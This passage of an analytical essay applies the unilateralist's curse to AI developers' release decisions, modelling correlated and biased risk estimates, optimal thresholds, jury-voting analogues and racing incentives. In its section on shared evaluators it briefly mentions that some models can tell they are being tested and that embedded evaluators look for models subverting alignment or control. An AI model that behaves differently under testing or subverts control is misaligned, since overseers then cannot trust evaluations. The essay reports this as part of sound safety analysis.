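largest error = σ(√ρ · C + √(1−ρ) · M)

C averages zero and M averages m_N, the expected maximum for independent errors. The most optimistic estimate therefore exceeds the truth by an average of

σ√(1−ρ) · m_N

For twelve developers, m_N is 1.629. At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the expected excess is 0.707 × 1.629, or 1.15σ, about the same as for five independent developers. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.73σ, which is between the values for two and three independent developers. A hundred developers at ρ = 0.5 have about the same expected excess as 16 independent ones.

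*Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution* (Owen and Steck, 1962) showed that the other moments also follow from the independent case for any ρ, including negative values down to −1/(N−1). Positive correlation also makes the top estimate less predictable. For twelve developers, its standard deviation rises from 0.57σ to 0.81σ at ρ = 0.5, because taking the maximum does not reduce the variation in the error they share.

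Lopes (2018), in *On the Maximum of Dependent Gaussian Random Variables*, uses the same decomposition and proves that the expected maximum is at most √(2(1−ρ) ln N), which is also its growth rate for large N. Because (1−ρ) ln N = ln(N^(1−ρ)), this suggests a rule of thumb that N correlated developers count as N^(1−ρ) independent ones. The rule is inaccurate for small groups, as √(2 ln N) is. At ρ = 0.5, it counts twelve developers as 3.5 independent ones and a hundred as 10, both well below the exact figures.

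### The chance that at least one crosses

Correlated probabilities don't multiply, but they do once we fix the shared error. Suppose C has the value s. Developer i then holds back if E_i is below (z − √ρ·s)/√(1−ρ), and since the private errors are independent, all N hold back with the Nth power of that probability. Averaging over s gives

P = 1 − ∫ φ(s) Φ((z − √ρ·s)/√(1−ρ))^N ds, with s running from −∞ to ∞

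With twelve developers, a gap of 2 and ρ = 0.5, the fraction inside Φ is 2.83 − s. If the shared error is zero, each developer has a 0.23% chance of crossing the threshold, and the chance that at least one of the twelve does so is 2.8%. The chance for the group rises to 34% if the shared error is one standard deviation towards optimism, and to 94% if it is two. The average over all values of s is 15%, compared with 24% for twelve independent developers and 2.3% for one developer.

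| Twelve developers | Expected excess | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | 1.63σ | 87% | 24% | 1.61% |
| ρ = 0.2 | 1.46σ | 75% | 21% | 1.55% |
| ρ = 0.5 | 1.15σ | 57% | 15% | 1.28% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 0.73σ | 38% | 8.6% | 0.75% |
| ρ = 1 | 0 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.13% |

The effective number of independent developers depends on the gap. At ρ = 0.5, the twelve developers are as likely to go wrong as about five independent ones at a gap of 1, seven at a gap of 2, and nine or ten at a gap of 3. Correlation therefore gives the least protection against the most dangerous systems. When errors are normally distributed, developers seldom all make a very large mistake together, even if they share half the variance, so each is almost a separate source of risk for mistakes that large. Real errors may behave differently. If very large mistakes usually come from a capability that everybody overlooked,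 developers will tend to make them together, and the number of developers will matter less than the table suggests.

### What correlation does not cure

The average number of developers who wrongly cross the threshold doesn't depend on ρ. With twelve developers and a gap of 2, it is 12 × 2.3%, or 0.27. Correlation concentrates the same average number of mistakes in fewer cases. When at least one of the twelve wrongly crosses, the average number who do is 1.1 if their errors are independent, 1.8 if ρ is 0.5 and 3.2 if ρ is 0.8. When errors are correlated, a developer that checks its judgment against the others' is therefore more likely to find that some of them share its mistake.

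*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports correlated errors among nine AI models used as judges on 1,000 items. All nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of items that all nine got wrong would have been less than one.

Asking all the developers doesn't average a shared error away either. The average of N estimates has variance

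σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/N)

As N grows, the second term shrinks toward zero but the first stays the same. At ρ = 0.5, the average of twelve estimates has a standard deviation of 0.74σ, and adding more developers cannot bring it below 0.71σ. If the twelve acted on their average, they would release a system with a gap of 2 only 0.33% of the time, far less than 15%. Infinitely many developers would lower that only to 0.23%, whereas with twelve independent estimates the mistake would be almost impossible. Bostrom and colleagues similarly expect majority voting to reduce the group's bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent.

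When averaged, N estimates with correlation ρ are worth N/(1 + (N−1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, twelve estimates are worth 1.8, and no number of estimates can be worth more than 1/ρ, which is 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) call such limits "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. The "two effective votes" of the nine AI judges is a figure of this kind. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes are worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent ones.

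Using 1.8 in place of N in the formula for the curse would understate the chance of a wrongful release at a gap of 2, giving 4% instead of 15%. Correlation quickly reduces the benefit of averaging, because averaging cancels private errors but leaves the shared one. It weakens the curse more slowly, because the most optimistic estimate still contains the largest private error, and some private error remains unless ρ is 1.

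### Shared error on top of disagreement

All these comparisons hold the total σ fixed and treat part of it as error that everyone shares. But the illustrative values of σ came mainly from how much people disagree, and disagreement reflects only the private part of the error. If the developers also share an error, the total σ is larger than those values.

Correlation can make a wrongful release less likely or more likely, depending on whether the shared error replaces part of the private error or adds to it. In the earlier example of twelve developers with σ = 1, a true risk of 10% and a threshold of 1%, independent errors led to a wrongful release 9.5% of the time. If half of the variance is shared, the figure falls to 6.4%. If the private errors keep a standard deviation of 1 and a shared error of the same size is added, it rises to 25%. The added error averages zero, so it doesn't change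 the expected error of the most optimistic estimate. But when it makes every developer too optimistic, at least one estimate is more likely to cross the threshold.

The figures that assume independent estimates exaggerate the danger if σ already covers every source of error. If σ covers only the scatter between developers, they understate the danger for a system this far from the threshold.

### Unequal correlations and Hartigan's bound

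Two companies with the same outside evaluator probably have more errors in common than two companies on different continents. Slepian's lemma, which Lopes's proof relies on, can bound the chance of a crossing in such cases. If every pairwise correlation in one group of normal errors is at most as high as the corresponding one in another group, the first group is at least as likely to have someone cross any given threshold. Suppose the correlation between any two of the twelve developers is between 0 and 0.5. At a gap of 2, the chance that at least one crosses is then between 15% and 24%, whatever the pattern of correlations.

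Hartigan (2014), in *Bounding the maximum of dependent random variables*, gives a lower bound that needs no limit on individual pairs. It uses λ, the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. To get λ, consider all weighted sums of the errors (in units of σ) whose squared weights add up to 1, and take the smallest variance that any of them has. With independent errors λ is 1. With equal positive correlation it is 1−ρ, as Lopes and Yao (2022), in *A sharp lower-tail bound for Gaussian maxima*, note. For large N, the largest error is at least roughly

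σ√(2λ ln N)

Lopes corrects Hartigan's abstract, which puts λ outside the square root. The bound guarantees that correlation alone can't stop the top error from growing with N, as long as λ stays above some fixed positive value.

For actual numbers of AI developers it is little help. The version for finite N, from the Hartigan (2013) preprint, requires at least 70 variables. With A = 2 ln N − 2.5, and in the form in which Lopes restates it, the largest error is at least

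σ(√λ · √(A − ln A) − 0.67√(1−λ))

at least half of the time. For a hundred developers at ρ = 0.5 this is about 1.07σ, while the true median is about 1.77σ. Hartigan found in simulations that the bound can be "quite conservative" when λ is small. If just two developers always make the same error, λ is zero and the bound is useless, however independent everyone else is.

In that case it is better to ignore the near-duplicates. Lopes shows that you can apply the bounds to any subset of the errors, since the largest error overall can't be smaller than the largest in the subset. If six of the twelve developers have pairwise correlations of at most 0.2, the expected excess for the whole group is at least √0.8 × 1.267σ, or 1.13σ, even if the other six copy them.

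### Developers of unequal quality

Unequal noise is easier to handle than correlation. Let the threshold lie a distance t above the true value, and let developer i have noise σ_i and a constant bias b_i, which is positive if it leans towards optimism. If the errors are otherwise independent,

P = 1 − Φ((t − b₁)/σ₁) × Φ((t − b₂)/σ₂) × … × Φ((t − b_N)/σ_N)

In an example with unbiased estimates, ten developers have σ = 1, two have σ = 2, and t is 2. The ten all hold back with probability 0.977^10, or 79%, and the two both hold back with probability 0.841², or 71%. All twelve therefore hold back 56% of the time, and at least one goes ahead 44% of the time, compared with 24% if all twelve had σ = 1.

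| Distance to the threshold (t) | All twelve with σ = 1 | Ten with σ = 1, two with σ = 2 | The two noisy developers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 92% | 52% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 14% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.04% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

When the system is only slightly too dangerous, the two noisy estimators make little difference, because one of the other ten would probably have released it anyway. At a distance of 4 from the threshold, the two account for nearly all the risk of release, and removing the other ten would barely reduce it. The two make up a sixth of the group but produce the most optimistic estimate about 40% of the time.

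Better assessment by one careful developer can't compensate for this. At t = 2, if one of twelve equal developers becomes a perfect judge, the chance of a wrongful release falls from 24% to 22%. If one developer's estimates instead become twice as noisy, the chance rises to 35%. Helping the least careful developers assess risk would therefore prevent more wrongful releases than helping the most careful, as long as the least careful can build the system.

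A constant bias has much the same effect as a more lenient threshold. If one of twelve developers with σ = 1 is always too optimistic by 1, it crosses a threshold at t = 2 with a probability of 16%, and the chance that at least one of the twelve crosses it is again 35%. With a bias of 2, these probabilities rise to 50% and 61%. If estimates are in log-odds, a developer with a bias of 1 typically estimates a 10% risk at 3.9%, and a bias of 1.65 is equivalent to raising the developer's risk threshold from 1% to 5%.

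Bias and noise call for different remedies, though. More testing reduces noise, which can offset a bias smaller than the distance to the threshold. At t = 2, a developer with a bias of 1 and σ = 0.5 is as likely to wrongly release the system as an unbiased one with σ = 1. But when the bias is larger than the distance to the threshold, reducing noise makes a wrong release more likely. A developer with a bias of 3 wrongly releases the system 84% of the time if σ is 1 and 98% of the time if σ is 0.5, because only a pessimistic random error can stop it. Over many decisions, a developer's record might eventually expose its bias.

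### How much do AI developers' judgments have in common?

Nobody appears to have measured ρ for AI developers, but research on experts in other fields gives reasons to expect it to be high. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, trace the correlation between experts to common data, similar training and similar ways of weighing evidence. In their model, each expert's judgment is a weighted average of the same pieces of information plus random error.

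In that model, interpreting the same evidence differently does little to reduce the correlation between developers' errors. Suppose two developers see the same two test results, whose errors are independent and equally large. One developer gives the first result twice the weight of the second, and the other does the opposite. If they add no errors of their own, their errors still have a correlation of 0.8. If each adds a private error with a quarter of the variance of its weighted average, the correlation is 0.64.

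Measured correlations between judgments are often that high or higher, but they can't simply be used as values of ρ, which is the correlation between errors. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast advertising sales from the same five figures, with an average correlation of 0.60. In other studies the average was 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Accurate judges agree because they all track the truth. If the standard deviation of the true values is three times that of the errors, judgments have a correlation of 0.9 even when the errors are independent.

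AI developers share some sources of evidence, and since autumn 2026 these have included outside evaluators working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR therefore works inside two of the three companies usually considered frontier developers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. More overlap is likely, because frontier companies have committed to giving outside evaluators this kind of access, according to Apollo Research's *Principles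 for Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

Public test results are a second common source. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evaluations of public models, which any developer can read, and warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. If METR's tests understate them, everyone who relies on the results will be too optimistic. Staff also carry methods and assumptions between companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI.

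Different evaluators can share an error if they follow the same practice. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside tests often covered only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Those tests could not show what the model had done earlier, during training or internal use, and some models can tell that they are being tested. Ten evaluators who all test only the final version can therefore miss the same problems that one would. Access during development should reduce this shared error, and if it does, ρ may fall even though more companies use the same evaluators.

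Other evidence never leaves the company. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Those developers can read METR's broad conclusions but must judge their own systems without most of the evidence behind them. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to several interpretations, so even people who see the same material may make different errors.

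An evaluator also may not see the same things at each company. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

Errors about a particular system are probably less correlated than errors about AI in general, since the most detailed evidence is private. Zero and one both look implausible for ρ, and 0.5 is a reasonable guess, though values as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.8 are hard to rule out. At a gap of 2, the chance that at least one of twelve developers' estimates crosses the threshold is 21% if ρ is 0.2 and 8.6% if it is 0.8, but uncertainty about σ matters more.

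Common evaluators should reduce the private noise, but they add a shared error from their own methods. In the earlier example of five developers, halving the private noise cut the chance of a wrongful release from 4.1% to about 1 in 250,000. But if the common tests that halve this noise also introduce a shared error with a standard deviation of 1, the chance is 4.3%, and the developers are no safer than when each relied on its own tests.

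## Can a developer correct for being the most optimistic?

A developer can allow for the chance that it is the most optimistic of N developers, but the usual correction for a noisy estimate does not do this. To do so, each developer has to ask what it should believe if all the others have held back. If everyone makes that correction and the errors are normally distributed, most of the curse disappears, though pooling the estimates works better still.

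### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Suppose we know roughly how good such systems are before we look at the evidence on any one of them. This knowledge is the prior. Let it be a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. If a developer with noise σ then gets an estimate x, Bayes' theorem gives an expected true value of

(τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

This is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean. Statisticians call the correction shrinkage because it moves the estimate toward μ. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result is to μ. With μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the correction halves every estimate, so a developer whose estimate is 1 should expect a true value of 0.5.

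Shrinkage solves a related problem that James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. When a decision-maker estimates the values of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, it tends to disappoint, because its estimate is probably high partly by luck. With three options that are all worth zero and a noise of 1, the average disappointment is 0.85, which is our m_3. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2 for thirty options. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. If the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

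Their remedy works because the decision-maker sees all the estimates. Shrinkage gives the right expected value for each option based on all the evidence, and choosing an option adds no new evidence, so the chosen option is worth, on average, exactly what the decision-maker expected. Even for a single decision-maker, though, the best correction depends on the objective, as *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows for randomised experiments. It treats an accurate value for the winner and low regret about the choice as different objectives.

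N AI developers each have one estimate of the same system and don't see the others' estimates, whereas Smith and Winkler's decision-maker has one estimate of each of several options. With a prior mean of zero, shrinkage makes a positive estimate smaller but never negative, so the threshold stays at zero. Every developer therefore makes the same decision as under the naive rule, and the chance of a wrongful release doesn't change.

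A pessimistic prior does raise the threshold. If μ is −1, the expected value is (x − 1)/2, so a developer needs an estimate above 1 before it goes ahead. But this corrects for most systems being bad, not for being the most optimistic developer, because the correction is the same whether there is one developer or twenty-two.

### If everyone else has held back

As we saw, one developer's choice changes the outcome only if all the others hold back. So a developer that cares about the outcome should ask what the system is worth in that case.

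Bidders in auctions have the same reason to be cautious. A rational bidder offers what the object would be worth given that the bid wins, which is less than their first estimate. Economists call this bid shading, and Bostrom and colleagues apply it to the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose there are five developers, and the prior and the noise are both standard normal. One developer has an estimate of 1, which shrinkage reduces to 0.5. If the other four follow the naive rule and have held back, their estimates must all be below zero. Given those four results and the one estimate of 1, the expected value of the system is −0.54, so the remaining developer should hold back too.

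How much a developer can infer from the others holding back depends on how cautious they are. If they are also cautious, they hold back more often, even from good systems, so their holding back is weaker evidence that a system is bad. We therefore need a threshold T that is right for each developer when all the others use it. At this threshold, a developer whose estimate is exactly T, and who knows that every other estimate is below T, should expect going ahead to have a value of zero.

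For two developers we can find T almost by hand:

1. Given an estimate of T, the true value v is normal with mean T/2 and variance 1/2.
2. If the true value is v, the other developer's estimate is below T with probability Φ(T − v).
3. The expected value when the other developer holds back is therefore zero if vΦ(T − v) averages zero over the distribution in step 1.
4. Write v as T/2 plus a deviation. The average of Φ(T − v) is the chance that the other developer's error plus this deviation comes to less than T/2. Their sum has variance 3/2, so the chance is Φ(T/√6), and T/2 contributes (T/2)Φ(T/√6) to the average in step 3.
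5. The deviation itself contributes −½√(2/3) φ(T/√6), by integration by parts. It is negative because the other developer is more likely to hold back when v is low.

Setting the sum to zero gives

T·Φ(T/√6) = √(2/3)·φ(T/√6)

The solution is T = 0.54. Bostrom and colleagues get the same number by choosing the threshold that maximizes the group's expected payoff. The two methods agree because a small change in a shared threshold alters the outcome only when the highest estimate is at the threshold. At the best threshold, the average payoff from acting in those cases must be zero, since otherwise raising or lowering the threshold would increase the group's expected payoff.

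### The best common threshold

Bostrom and colleagues report a threshold of about 1 for four actors. Solving the same condition numerically gives the other thresholds in the table. The last two columns compare the average payoff with that of someone who always knows the true value.

| N | Best threshold | Payoff with the naive rule | Payoff with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 71% | 71% |
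| 2 | 0.54 | 71% | 77% |
| 3 | 0.82 | 65% | 80% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 58% | 82% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 53% | 83% |
| 12 | 1.60 | 32% | 87% |
| 22 | 1.88 | 21% | 89% |

Each additional developer improves the group's decisions if they all use the right threshold, whereas under the naive rule each developer after the second makes them worse. The group releases the system whenever the highest estimate exceeds T, so it decides as well as one person who sees only the highest estimate and knows that it is the highest of N. That person can subtract the expected excess, which leaves only the variation of the maximum around its average. As we saw, this variation shrinks as N grows.

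At these thresholds, a system with a true value of exactly zero has close to an even chance of release, so the thresholds are almost the same as those we found earlier for keeping P constant at a gap of zero. If the prior is centred on zero, the best threshold for twelve developers stays between 1.51 and 1.63 however widely true values vary. Moving the prior's centre changes the thresholds more. With a prior mean of −1, a single developer should use a threshold of 1, and each of twelve developers should use a threshold just under 2.

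In the log-odds example with σ = 1, suppose that 1% is the highest risk worth accepting and that true risks centre on that level. Each of twelve developers should then go ahead only if its own estimate is below about 0.2%. The group would then behave roughly like one developer with a threshold of 1%. The chance that somebody releases a system with a true risk of 10% would fall from 9.5% to about 0.04%. A system with a true risk of 0.5%, which is low enough to release, would still be released 91% of the time. But this calculation assumes that harms and benefits are proportional to log-odds. If a catastrophe is much worse than a missed opportunity, the threshold should be even lower.

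### Why the naive rule is not an equilibrium

Game theorists worked out the same logic for juries. When a conviction requires a unanimous vote, any one juror can cause an acquittal, just as any one developer can release a system. Acquitting a guilty defendant corresponds to releasing a harmful system, and convicting an innocent one corresponds to every developer withholding a good system. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that if jurors vote strategically, requiring unanimity can lead to a high probability of both errors.

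Their model is simpler than ours. The action is either good or harmful, with equal probability. Each actor privately receives a signal, good or bad, that is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The naive rule is to act on a good signal.

A rule is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by departing from it while the others keep to it. Suppose that all the others follow the naive rule and you have a good signal. Your choice matters only if the other N − 1 actors all received bad signals. One of those cancels yours, which leaves N − 2 bad signals, and the odds that the action is good are

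((1−p)/p)^(N−2)

With fifteen actors and p = 75%, those odds are 1 to 1.6 million. An actor should hold back despite a good signal, so the naive rule is not an equilibrium for three or more actors.

Always holding back isn't an equilibrium either. If the others hold back whatever their signals, you learn nothing when they do. Your only evidence is then your own signal, which is right 75% of the time, so you should act on it. But the others can reason in the same way, so everyone would be acting on their own signal again.

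The way out is to randomise. Let each actor with a good signal go ahead with probability r, and let nobody act on a bad one. A good signal makes the odds 3 to 1 in favour of acting. For an actor to be willing to randomise, the restraint of the other fourteen has to bring those odds back to exactly even. Each of them holds back with probability 1 − 0.75r if the action is good and 1 − 0.25r if it is harmful, so the condition is

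((1 − 0.75r)/(1 − 0.25r))^14 = 1/3

The solution is r = 0.145, so each actor should act on a good signal only about 15% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention this kind of strategy in an endnote to their working paper. Their example is a green light that is correct 75% of the time, and they observe that each actor should be less likely to act on it as the group grows. They also cite a proof by Armstrong that when identical actors share a goal, the best rule for all of them to use is a Nash equilibrium.

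A release decision is left to chance in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's approach because the signal has only two values, so an actor can't be more or less confident. Duggan and Martinelli (1998), in *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries*, let signals vary continuously and find a cut-off instead. Jurors with evidence on one side of it vote to convict, and those on the other side vote to acquit. When stronger signals are always stronger evidence, this is the only symmetric equilibrium in which votes depend on the evidence, and no other rule that all the jurors share does better. The thresholds in the table above are cut-offs of this kind.

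### Does rationality remove the problem?

One could conclude that the curse afflicts only irrational actors. It is true that the chance of a harmful action no longer approaches 1 as N grows. With 75% accurate signals, fifteen naive actors take a harmful action 99% of the time. Rational ones do much better, but they still make many mistakes:

| Rational actors | Chance of acting on a good signal | Harmful action taken | Good action missed |
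|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 6% |
| 3 | 70% | 44% | 11% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% |
| No limit | tends to 0 | 42% | 19% |

Averaged over good and harmful actions, one actor is wrong 25% of the time, a group of fifteen rational actors 30%, and a group of unlimited size 31%. A group would be wrong less often if it picked one member at random to decide.

The figures in the last row come from a short calculation. Suppose that an actor goes ahead only if it thinks the action is good with a probability above q, which has been 50% so far, and that q is less than p. As N grows, r shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so Nr approaches a constant c. Everybody then holds back with probability e^(−pc) if the action is good and e^(−(1−p)c) if it is harmful. The ratio of these two has to equal k = q(1−p)/((1−q)p), which fixes c and gives

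harmful action taken: 1 − k^((1−p)/(2p−1))

good action missed: k^(p/(2p−1))

For p = 75% and q = 50%, k is 1/3 and the exponents are 0.5 and 1.5. Demanding more certainty makes harmful actions less likely but missed good ones more likely. If actors require a 70% probability that the action is good, a large group takes a harmful action 12% of the time and misses a good one 69% of the time. Better evidence reduces both errors. With signals that are 95% accurate and q back at 50%, a large group takes a harmful action 15% of the time and misses a good one 4% of the time.

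But in the earlier table, where errors were normally distributed, rational developers got better as their number grew. Which result applies depends on how strong a single developer's evidence can be. Duggan and Martinelli prove that mistakes under unanimity persist in juries of any size if the evidence meets a certain condition, which is guaranteed to hold if there is a limit to how sure any juror can become of guilt or of innocence. A signal that is right 75% of the time has such a limit, but normal errors don't, because a high enough estimate can outweigh any amount of restraint by others. In a revised version of the paper, Duggan and Martinelli (1999) show that without their condition the chance of a mistake may go to zero as the jury grows.

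Suppose the true value is either 0.67 or −0.67, and each of fifteen developers estimates it with a normal error that has a standard deviation of 1, so that each estimate has the right sign 75% of the time. With the best common threshold, about 1.7, the group releases a harmful system 13% of the time and misses a good one 8% of the time. Those rates are 43% and 18% when each developer has only a yes-or-no signal that is right 75% of the time. The group does better with estimates because developers can use the strength of the evidence as well as its direction. Adding more developers reduces the errors only slowly. A thousand would still be wrong about 2.4% of the time, while fifteen taking a majority vote would be wrong 1.7% of the time.

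How well rational developers could avoid the curse therefore depends on how common very large errors are. If an extremely favourable estimate usually reflects a broken test, it is much weaker evidence than it would be if errors were normally distributed, and the less reassuring result is the better guide.

### Could real developers make the correction?

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually reason in this way. Their calculation assumes that everyone knows the prior, the noise and the number of actors, that the errors are independent, and that all the others use the same strategy. They add that people have limited ability to calculate, and that the value of a real initiative is seldom a single number. The working paper notes that the model could include an unknown number of actors, differing priors and shared information, but would then be far more complex.

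Shared information is manageable. If half of the error variance is common to all twelve developers, the best threshold falls from 1.60σ to about 1.14σ, because the highest estimate then exceeds the truth by less. Mistakes about N or σ are more serious. If 22 developers all use the threshold for twelve, a system with a true value of zero goes ahead 71% of the time, instead of about half the time. If twelve developers use the right multiple of σ but the noise is one and a half times what they think, as it could easily be, such a system goes ahead 84% of the time.

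Differing priors don't justify the naive rule. Even if a developer starts from a different prior than its competitors, their restraint should lower its estimate if it believes they have relevant evidence. It can ignore their restraint only if it thinks their judgments carry no information.

Limited reasoning is harder to dismiss. A developer has to imagine several unfavourable assessments it has never seen and combine them correctly with its own. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, find that people don't recognise that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence. For example, if an event has a prior probability of 1%, one signal that is ten times likelier when the event is real raises the probability to 9%, and a second, independent signal of the same strength raises it to 50%. They also show that replacing Bayesian reasoning with the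 methods people commonly use can dramatically change the outcome of a voting game.

Some people and firms do seem to adjust. According to Duggan and Martinelli, the results of jury experiments that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in the 1990s were roughly consistent with the equilibrium. Guarnaschelli and colleagues found in 2000 that individual jurors in experiments took the unanimity rule into account when voting, although the theory predicted the verdicts of whole juries less well. In 2003 Hendricks and colleagues found that firms in federal auctions bid much as rational bidders would, unlike the students who overpaid for jars of coins.

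The auction evidence is encouraging, but it probably doesn't apply well to AI. A firm that overpays for a drilling tract eventually learns what the tract was worth and can bid lower next time. A developer that releases a dangerous system will usually see nothing go wrong, and may conclude that its estimate was sound.

### Pooling, voting and letting one member decide

Other remedies don't require anyone to reason about hypothetical assessments. Bostrom and colleagues compare several of them for five actors, and the table below does the same under the same assumptions. Payoffs are again shares of the payoff with perfect knowledge, averaged over the prior.

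| Rule for five developers | Average payoff | Releases a system worth −1 | Misses a system worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the average of all estimates | 91% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 88% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Best common threshold | 83% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| One designated developer decides | 71% | 16% | 16% |
| Naive rule | 53% | 58% | 0.01% |

Pooling does best because it uses all the information, and a majority vote is close behind even though it discards how strongly each member feels. The designated decider in the paper's example is the tallest member, and even this arbitrary choice of one judge removes the group's bias towards action. Bostrom and colleagues describe the rule's payoff as nearly reaching that of the threshold. Averaged over the prior, it is about 15% lower, a loss worth accepting if nobody trusts the others to calculate a threshold. Shared errors reduce the benefit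 of averaging. If half of the error variance is common to all five members, acting on the average achieves 79%, while one decider still achieves 71%.

Developers can pool much of what they know without sharing all their evidence. Duggan and Martinelli point out that when jurors share a goal and each has only a two-valued signal, a single straw vote reveals everything they know. With continuous evidence, a few rounds of voting can't convey it all. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) identifies conditions, some of them involving communication, under which jurors do best to vote honestly, and finds that unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. By this argument, unilateral decisions are dangerous because the actors decide without knowing one another's assessments. If five developers honestly told each other what they thought of a system before release, they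 could get much closer to the result in the first row of the table without a formal vote.

Bostrom and colleagues expect disagreements to survive thorough discussion, as they did among the forecasters who debated AI risk for eight weeks. Robert Aumann proved that rational people with the same prior can't disagree once each knows what the others believe, knows that they know it, and so on, but real people start from different priors. Sharing the evidence may also be harmful if it describes how to build something dangerous.

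For these cases Bostrom and colleagues suggest that members keep their own beliefs but defer to the group in how they act. They can follow existing laws and institutions, hold a majority vote, or, where no vote is possible, act only if they judge that a majority would approve. This last rule helps even when people overestimate how many others agree with them, as long as the most optimistic know they are unusually optimistic. Groups have also created a procedure where none existed, as American microbiologists did in mid-1974 when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced agreed guidelines.

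Deferring to the group would also have stopped some unilateral acts that many people now admire. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the others with access to the papers would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful unilateral acts may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a wider group of voters might have supported Ellsberg.

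A vote among those able to take an action leaves out anyone who never developed the ability because they thought the action was a bad idea. If the organisations most worried about advanced AI don't build it, a vote among those that do will lean towards optimism. A wider vote could include outsiders, but they may lack the information to judge.

A vote also has no effect on a member that won't accept the result. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations that vote on whether to act. Four agree to abide by the majority, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless. For a system worth −1, one such developer among five raises the chance of a wrongful release from 3% to 17%, which is slightly higher than the chance if it were the only developer.

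## How well does the model fit the way AI developers decide?

A developer may go ahead regardless of the others because it expects a rival to release a similar system anyway and prefers to be first, even if it isn't the most optimistic about the risk. The model leaves this out because it assumes that every developer cares only about the common good, judges the system once, and applies a fixed threshold to an action that nobody else can prevent. AI companies don't fully meet any of these conditions. Some of the differences make a dangerous release more likely than the formulas give, and others make it less likely.

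### How rivalry moves the threshold

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any human cognitive task. Whoever deploys first, the leader, pays a cost I and ends the race. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, and the other player, the follower, gets a share S of that value. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Their payoffs are

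leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1−π)D

The catastrophe costs both players the same, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V exceeds

I / ((1−2S)π)

and D doesn't appear in this trigger. But deploying is better than leaving AGI undeployed only if V exceeds (I + (1−π)D)/((1−S)π), which does rise with D.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), I is 1 and π is 90%. Each player then wants to deploy before the other once V passes 1.11, however bad the catastrophe would be. But players expect to gain from deploying only if V is above 2.22 when D is 10, or above 12.2 when D is 100. The paper calls the range between 1.11 and this higher threshold the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe widens the range by raising only its upper end.

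This result assumes that both players are equally safe. If one of them trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, and S is still zero, its trigger becomes

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

A larger D now lowers the trigger. If the player puts its own risk of catastrophe at 10% and its rival's at 11%, the trigger is 1.00 when D is 10, 0.56 when D is 50, and zero when D is 100. The more a player fears the catastrophe, the sooner it moves, because it believes the world is slightly safer if it moves first. The paper attributes this reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI. It fits OpenAI's Sam Altman least well, because the paper cites his arguments for gradual deployment and keeping democracies ahead, not for being more careful than competitors.

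Nobody in this model makes an estimation error. In the unilateralist's curse, an error carries a developer's estimate across a fixed threshold, while here rivalry moves the threshold. Rearranging the last condition shows by how much. A player prefers to go first if

own risk < rival's risk + (πV − I)/D

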